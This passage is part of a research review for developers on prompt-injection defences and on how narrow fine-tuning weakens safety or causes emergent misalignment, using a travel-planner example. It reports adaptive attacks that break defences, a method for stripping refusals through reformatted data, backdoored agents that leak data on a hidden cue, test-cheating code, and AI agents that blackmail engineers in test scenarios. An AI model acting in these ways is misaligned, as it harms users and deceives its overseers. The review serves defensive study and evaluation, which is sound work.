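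Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, OpenAI's later version, give the rule a formal definition. Let Cᵢ be the set of answers that satisfy the instructions at level i, counting down from the highest, and let Bᵢ be the set still allowed after that level. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets share any answer, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

If the planner's developer allows only travel advice and the customer asks for Spanish, the model gives travel advice in Spanish. If the customer asks for something the developer forbids, the model ignores the request. But the hotel's hidden instruction conflicts with neither the developer's instructions nor the customer's, so a model applying the formula literally would follow it. Wallace and colleagues avoided this by training the model to ignore every instruction in search results. That is safer, but it would also stop a coding agent from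 following a project's own setup notes.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple rules that a short program can check, such as keeping a PIN secret. During training, another model kept revising its attacks against the current version of GPT-5-Mini. They also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, so the model couldn't score well by refusing everything. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On an internal test of injections against agents, it rose from 44% to 100%.

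StruQ, by Chen, Piet and colleagues, separates instructions from data with reserved markers, and a filter deletes those markers from incoming data so that an attacker can't forge them. Like Jatmo, StruQ starts from a base model, but it trains the model to follow instructions in the trusted part and ignore any in the data. SecAlign uses preference training on pairs of answers, teaching the model to prefer the one that does the developer's task over the one that obeys the injection. *LocalAlign* (2026) proposes a successor but still treats a later release, Meta SecAlign, as the best fine-tuned defence.

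### What adaptive attackers did to these defences

The early tests of these defences used fixed lists of attacks. An adaptive attacker instead sees how the defended model responds, changes the injection and tries again. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that known handwritten injections succeeded against StruQ close to 0% of the time, but injections refined by an optimisation algorithm succeeded about 60%.

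Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, then attacked 12 defences of various kinds, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original papers. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, and in every case tried against StruQ. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents with tools, the Meta SecAlign paper had reported a 2% success rate for fixed attacks, and an adaptive search raised it to 96%. Most of the attacks on the trained models made untrusted text resemble a higher-ranking message, which fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models infer a speaker's role from how a passage sounds.

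An ordinary criminal would not necessarily achieve those rates. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and often detailed feedback, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. The distinction matters less for a downloadable model, because an attacker can experiment on a private copy and then use only the injection that works.

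*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. Some defences that did well against fixed attacks, including Meta SecAlign, had adaptive attack success rates of up to 50%. The adaptive tests used 40 cases selected for being vulnerable, while the fixed tests used 420, so the selection may explain part of the increase.

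OpenAI's newer training resisted attacks better, but not completely. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to break rules the model was supposed to keep. For each combination of model and task type, the attackers shared a bounty, usually about $510. They succeeded on 36.2% of their assignments against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the trained version, although they made more attempts on the trained version (52 on average, up from 33). Adding a second model to check the answers reduced this to 7.1%. The team also trained an attacking model against the finished defence, and its success rate started low but kept rising during training. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also cites several evaluations that found the instruction hierarchy brittle in commercial models.

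He and colleagues argue that defences fail because they learn to judge whether a text looks like a known injection, and an attacker can reword it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) similarly warns that training on handwritten attacks covers too little of what attackers might try. Supervised fine-tuning for scoping had the same weakness with unfamiliar requests.

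The clearest evidence comes from small detectors, whose only task is to recognise injections. Nasr and colleagues tested four, at least three of them small language models fine-tuned to classify text as safe or malicious. Adaptive attacks got past one detector 71% of the time and past the other three more than 90% of the time. New types of injection can also expose weaknesses, even without an adaptive attacker. *PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) extended two existing benchmarks with new techniques and inputs that mix several tasks. It tested eight defences, including SecAlign and a fine-tuned detector called DataSentinel, and found clear weaknesses in defences that had worked on their original benchmarks. Wang and colleagues were promoting their own defence, which could have biased the comparison, but the attacks by Nasr and colleagues also defeated DataSentinel.

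With RETA, the defence that He and colleagues propose, the model reasons before each action about whether that action follows from the user's task, whatever the retrieved text looks like. Its training rewards a simulated attacker for finding varied attacks as well as successful ones. Each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the averages on the two models were 2.9% and 3.8%. However, He and colleagues ran these tests themselves, on small models, and most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked nearly perfect in their designers' tests. RETA might also miss the hotel's instruction, because recommending a hotel follows from the customer's task.

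### Which property protects

A narrow task alone doesn't seem to protect a model from injected instructions. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo had only one task and followed every injected instruction, and Google Translate also has only one task. A developer who fine-tunes an ordinary chat model on travel conversations should expect little resistance to injection unless the training includes injections that the model learns to ignore.

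Jatmo probably succeeds mostly because its base model wasn't trained to follow instructions, but no experiment has isolated this effect. A clean test would fine-tune the base and chat versions of one model on the same task, then attack both in the same way. Llama 2 comes in both versions, so the test would be cheap, but nobody seems to have published it. The protection also seems incomplete, since attacks succeeded 10% to 25% of the time in the retest, and a developer has to give up conversational ability to get it.

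Removing tools, by contrast, limits what a successful injection can do. A hijacked summariser that can't send messages or open files can only write a bad summary. In the formula for expected harm, this lowers h but does not change p. It helps least when the attacker wants to control the output itself, such as a CV score that decides who gets an interview.

The travel planner needs its tools, but its developer could give the riskiest reading to a separate model that has none. A Jatmo-style model could summarise hotel reviews for the planner, although an injection might survive in the summary. Returning only a score from 1 to 5, checked by ordinary code, would be safer because a single digit can't carry an instruction, though an attacker might still push the score up.

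## When narrow fine-tuning makes behaviour worse outside the task

The travel planner's developer probably starts from a chat model that already refuses to help with fraud or weapons. Earlier training taught the model those refusals by adjusting its weights, and fine-tuning changes the same weights. Fine-tuning may therefore improve the planner's travel advice and still make its behaviour worse in conversations unrelated to travel.

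Narrow fine-tuning can make behaviour worse outside the task in two ways. The model can lose some of its safety training and comply with harmful requests it used to refuse, which matters mainly when users make such requests. It can also develop emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of flawed examples leads to harmful or deceptive answers to ordinary questions, which can hurt users who asked something innocent.

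### Loss of earlier safety training

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. After one pass through the data, the model trained on Alpaca complied with 16.1% of a set of harmful instructions, and the model trained on Dolly complied with 12.1%. The original model complied with none of them.

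Alpaca and Dolly are open-ended data sets, so they don't represent narrow tasks well. In *Do as I Do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the same Llama model on seven data sets of questions with definite answers, including maths problems, true-or-false questions and multiple-choice exams. In the usual format for each data set, the fine-tuned models still complied with 0% of the harmful instructions. On a second set of harmful questions, the original model complied with 19% and the fine-tuned ones with 14% to 18%.

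This is probably because open-ended data reward a model for doing whatever the user asks, which can override its training to refuse. Learning to answer "A" or "B" gives it much less practice in obeying. A developer who wants a classifier therefore has less reason to worry than the planner's developer, whose two years of customer conversations look much more like Alpaca than like a multiple-choice exam.

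Eiras and colleagues then acted as a malicious customer of a fine-tuning service. They took PIQA, a set of 16,113 questions about everyday physical reasoning, and changed how the examples were presented while keeping the questions harmless. One version added text that described the model as completely obedient, another turned each question into a command with a full-sentence answer, and a third did both. The table gives the share of harmful instructions the model complied with and its accuracy on PIQA, which was 69.9% before fine-tuning.

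| Training data | PIQA accuracy | No safety examples | Ordinary safety examples added | Safety examples in the task's format added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual format | 81.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Obedience text | 74.2% | 8.3% | 25.2% | 0.19% |
| Commands | 75.7% | 64.4% | 42.9% | 0.19% |
| Commands and obedience text | 72.7% | 79.8% | 77.1% | 0.19% |

Task accuracy rose in every version, so a developer who checked only that would have seen an improvement. A moderation filter would not have helped much either, because OpenAI's filter flagged at most 0.61% of the examples in any version of any data set.

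The last two columns show the effect of making half of the training data harmful requests paired with refusals. Ordinary safety examples barely reduced compliance in the worst versions, and with the obedience text they increased it. Eiras and colleagues had another model rewrite the same examples in the style of the customer's data, which reduced compliance to about one request in 500. In most cases, compliance fell below 5% even when rewritten safety examples made up only 1% of the data. PIQA accuracy fell by less than one percentage point with the usual format, but by much more with the commands.

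Adding safety data carelessly can make a model less safe. When the team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on ordinary PIQA data mixed with the 100 longest safety examples, its compliance rose from 0% to 39%. The paper doesn't explain why, but the result is a good reason to test a model after adding safety examples.

Otherwise, the newer Llama model behaved much like the older one. It complied with 0% of the harmful instructions after ordinary PIQA training and about 65% after training on either version with commands. GPT-3.5 complied with 0.19% after ordinary training and 28% to 56% after training on the three malicious versions. These models are all old, and later ones have probably had better safety training, so the exact rates are a poor guide to a model released in 2026. The newer experiments with open models described below concern emergent misalignment, and they give no reason to think fine-tuning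 leaves recent models' earlier training intact.

### Insecure code and its controls

Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security vulnerabilities. According to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. It suggested that AI should enslave humans when asked for philosophical thoughts. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports misaligned answers about 50% of the time for GPT-4.1.

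Not all narrow training causes this broad misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes two controls in which Betley and colleagues did not find it. In one, they trained on secure code. In the other, they trained on the same insecure code as before but changed the users' requests, so that each user asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching.

The insecure-code model differs from both controls in that it was trained to give harmful answers to users who didn't ask for them. The secure-code model's task was just as narrow, so narrowness alone can't be the cause. Nor can insecure code be the whole cause, because the teaching control was trained on the same insecure code.

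In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison at OpenAI on a larger scale. They generated 6,000 requests in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and wrote three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. In every subject, GPT-4o became misaligned after training on either kind of wrong answer, but never after training on the correct ones. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder to find.

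In a preliminary experiment, however, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless text written by people, and after 5 to 10 training steps some of its answers were mildly misaligned and slightly incoherent. The correct answers in the main experiment were synthetic, so they probably resembled what GPT-4o would have written already, and training on them would have changed the model little. A travel company's conversations come from human staff, which makes them more like the text in the preliminary experiment. The controls are strong evidence that flawed answers cause emergent misalignment, but weaker evidence that a developer can train on any set of accurate human answers without side effects.

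The proportion of bad data needed also varied between domains. With the total fixed at 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code it appeared only at 75%. A travel company that trains on answers from staff who make occasional mistakes is presumably well below either level, but one that trains on the output of a faulty older chatbot might exceed them.

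### Why a narrow fault spreads

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to personas, which are patterns of character that a model learned from its original training text. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many features. One feature that was more active in the misaligned models normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed such answers.

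A simplified version of the argument treats the model as a mixture of personas k:

p(y | x) = Σₖ p(k | x) × p(y | x, k).

Training on an answer favours the personas that were likely to give it. Suppose a malicious persona has a weight of 1% and would slip a vulnerability into the code 90% of the time, while the helpful persona would do so 0.1% of the time. Training on code with the vulnerability would multiply the odds of the malicious persona by 900 and raise its weight to about 90%. If the user had asked for vulnerable code to use in a class, both personas would supply it, so the odds would hardly change. These numbers are invented, and gradient training does not literally perform this calculation, but the example shows how the same code can have such different effects in the two conditions.

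Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering single features in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The team searched a million web documents for text connected with the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Giordani proposes that fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier alignment and lets the base model's behaviour return. On a sample answer about killing people, the base model and the misaligned model assigned similar probabilities to the text, while the ordinary chat model gave it a much lower probability. But Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It showed no general misalignment at first, but after training on wrong answers it became about as misaligned as the ordinary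 version. This suggests that the loss of safety training is not the only cause.

The persona account has also met a serious challenge. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread is ordinary generalisation, which depends on how similar a new prompt is to the training data. Let h(x) be the original model's activations for prompt x, and c the average of h over the training prompts. Their measure is

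distance(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), c).

In one study, researchers fine-tuned models such as Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-3-27B on insecure code or bad advice, then tested them on 822 prompts from a public chat collection. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the answer tended to be. The average rank correlation over 12 combinations of model and data was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. This somewhat overstates the strength of the relationship, because the team averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the network layer that worked best. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

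In their most useful experiment for developers, Li and colleagues changed only the format of the data, rewriting bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice. Such changes cut misalignment by 52.5% on average across the models and data sets. Advice resembles the open-ended questions in the tests more than code does, which may be why the bad advice in Wang and colleagues' experiments did more damage than the insecure code.

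They also found no single direction of misalignment that worked for every model. Removing the direction they extracted from an insecure-code model made a medical-advice model more misaligned. Telling a model to play an evil character also produced harmful answers, but these did not show the same relationship to distance. They take this as evidence against the persona account. A persona whose weight depends on the prompt, as p(k | x) does in the formula above, would fit both teams' results better than a complete change of character. The distance measure is also practical, because a developer with an open model can calculate it before training.

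### How solid the effect is

Other laboratories have reproduced the basic effect, including on newer models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its honesty score on a separate test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

The size and persistence of the effect are less certain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect was very sensitive to apparently minor features of the training data. This sensitivity is relevant to one of OpenAI's more hopeful results, in which Wang and colleagues retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code and reduced its misaligned answers from about 15% to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. *An Emergent Mirage* found equally quick recoveries, but traced them largely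 to a difference in answer length. Once the lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

A recovered model may also keep misbehaving in situations like those it trained on. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises a study by Dubiński and colleagues, who tried diluting the bad data and fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards. Both measures hid the misalignment from general tests, but it remained on prompts that resembled the training context. For example, if the planner had learned to give reckless advice about mountain hikes, a retrained version might answer general questions well but give reckless advice again when a customer asked about a glacier.

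### Asking for the fault during training

If flawed answers do less damage when the user has asked for them, a developer can add the request deliberately. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing each training input x with a version x′ that asked for the undesired behaviour, while leaving the answer y unchanged. It then fine-tuned the model on these pairs with the usual loss, but gave it the ordinary x in use. Because x′ already accounts for the fault, training puts less pressure on the model to produce the fault without the request.

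The experiments covered four settings: code that cheated on tests, restaurant ratings distorted by an irrelevant detail, flattery in maths tutoring and abuse in online arguments. In the coding experiment, every training answer passed the visible test by hard-coding the expected result. Training on this data normally taught the model to cheat. When the training prompts also asked for code that worked only on the visible test, the model cheated less and wrote more correct solutions. With two of the four instructions, it did better than before fine-tuning, apparently because it still learned the format and syntax of the answers.

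Small changes in wording can matter. In the maths setting, an instruction to behave as if the user's solution was correct reduced flattery, but changing "behave" to "respond" removed much of the benefit. Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing instructions that strongly produce the fault in the original model. Instructions that produced the fault more strongly tended to protect against it better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90, but this selection method failed on a base model that didn't follow instructions.

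Inoculation also requires the developer to know what is wrong with the data. If the planner's developer knows that the conversations contain overconfident visa advice, correcting or deleting those answers may be easier than inoculation. Inoculation is most useful when the same answer has both good and bad qualities, and removing the bad ones would lose the good ones.

Users who find the right sentence can also still trigger the behaviour, much as they might extract a password kept in the prompt. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) fine-tuned three recent open models on harmful advice with an inoculation prompt and some clean examples. In the informative tests, typing the prompt's English wording made 12% to 32% of answers misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues also found that sentences that resemble an inoculation prompt in form can trigger misalignment even when they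 mean the opposite. A system prompt telling the planner never to give dangerous advice might therefore bring the advice back.

Africa and Holmes instead use a new token that nobody can type. They first use about a thousand pairs of good and bad answers to teach the unmodified model what the token means. They then fine-tune with the token as the inoculation prompt and delete it before release. In the same tests, typing the English wording then made at most 8% of answers misaligned.

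The variant worked against cheating on tasks but not against flattery or abuse. On abuse, typing the English request brought back more of the behaviour than it did after ordinary inoculation. One of the three models also lost part of a harmless trait that the researchers wanted to keep. An automated search using the model's weights brought back some of the bad behaviour in two models, which supports Africa and Holmes' conclusion that the method hides the behaviour rather than removing it. The method may be enough for a hosted chatbot, but it gives weak protection to a model whose weights anyone can download.

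### Training on reasons

Inoculation is meant to stop bad behaviour from spreading. When Anthropic tried to make good behaviour spread, it had the same problem with narrow data.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional scenarios in which an AI agent had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these scenarios on average. The researchers think the main cause was that its safety training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools.

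Training the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. Generating the training answers with an instruction that made the assistant explain its ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%, and adding more data of this kind lowered it to about 1%.

In another data set, which had almost nothing in common with the tests, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice without using tools. Training on 3 million tokens of this data matched the best result, which had taken about 85 million, and did better on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. The quality of the answers was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude revised each answer to fit the principles Anthropic has written for it, the rate was 19%.

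This is the reverse of emergent misalignment, since narrow training on good advice improved behaviour elsewhere. But training on good examples doesn't always carry over so well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like the tests, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A low rate of misbehaviour on tests that resemble the training scenarios can therefore be misleading. Similarly, models trained to refuse a few kinds of task often accepted others.

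Kutasov and colleagues also trained on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs. A large set of these texts reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and in their experiments the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from a similar approach. Training on documents about misaligned AIs worsened behaviour in settings close to the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later reasoning training. In more realistic tests of chats and agents, it made little difference whether the documents showed aligned or misaligned AIs.

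The results may conflict because the documents, the models or the later training differed, and neither company has tested the other's method on its own models. For now, it would be unwise to expect a modest set of principles or stories to protect a fine-tuned planner. Anthropic's results also depended on large-scale training that few developers could copy, although the advice data set was small enough to be worth trying.

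### What screening the data misses

Screening the training data is still sensible, since correct answers prevented emergent misalignment in most of the controlled experiments, but it is harder than searching for offensive material. The restructured PIQA examples contained nothing harmful. Identical insecure code caused misalignment in some cases but not in others, and a filter that checks only the answers can't distinguish between them.

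Finding subtly wrong health or legal advice requires someone who knows the subject. Checking a sample can show roughly how common errors are, but even a small share of errors may change the model internally. Wang and colleagues found that the dubious-character feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, even though the model still scored zero on the misalignment tests.

Someone who controls the training can hide a problem more thoroughly. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes models that researchers trained to behave normally until a hidden cue appears and then send out private data. Ordinary testing is unlikely to include the cue, which is another reason to choose suppliers carefully and limit where an agent can send information.

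### What to measure before and after fine-tuning

The planner's developer should run the same tests on the original model and the fine-tuned one, with the system prompt that customers' conversations will use. Without the original model's results, the developer could easily blame fine-tuning for faults that were already there. Llama 2, for example, complied with 19% of one set of harmful questions before anyone fine-tuned it.

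The tests should cover at least:

- Harmful requests, both as plain questions and in the format of the training data.
- Harmless open-ended questions, some far from travel and some close to it, with a check for dangerous, dishonest or illegal advice.
- Legitimate travel requests, with separate figures for wrong answers and unnecessary refusals.
- Situations where the planner can use its tools to do something the customer hasn't authorised.

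The tests should include questions close to the training data, because misalignment is often strongest there. A standard set of questions about philosophy or world domination could miss that a model gives reckless hiking advice. If the developer used inoculation, the tests should also include the inoculation prompt, paraphrases of it and sentences that say the opposite.

The number of answers a developer checks also matters. If 1% of a model's answers are bad, a developer who checks 50 has a 61% chance of finding nothing wrong. Checking 300 reduces that chance to 5%. If only 0.1% are bad, it takes about 3,000 answers to reach the same 5%. A model can do most of the grading, but people need to check a sample of its decisions. In Li and colleagues' study, the correlation between the automatic and human scores was only about 0.6.

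A developer with access to a model's activations can also look for changes in features linked to misbehaviour. Most developers who fine-tune through a hosted service can't do this and have to judge the model by its answers. They should keep the original model available and repeat the tests after every new round of training, including any round meant to repair an earlier one.
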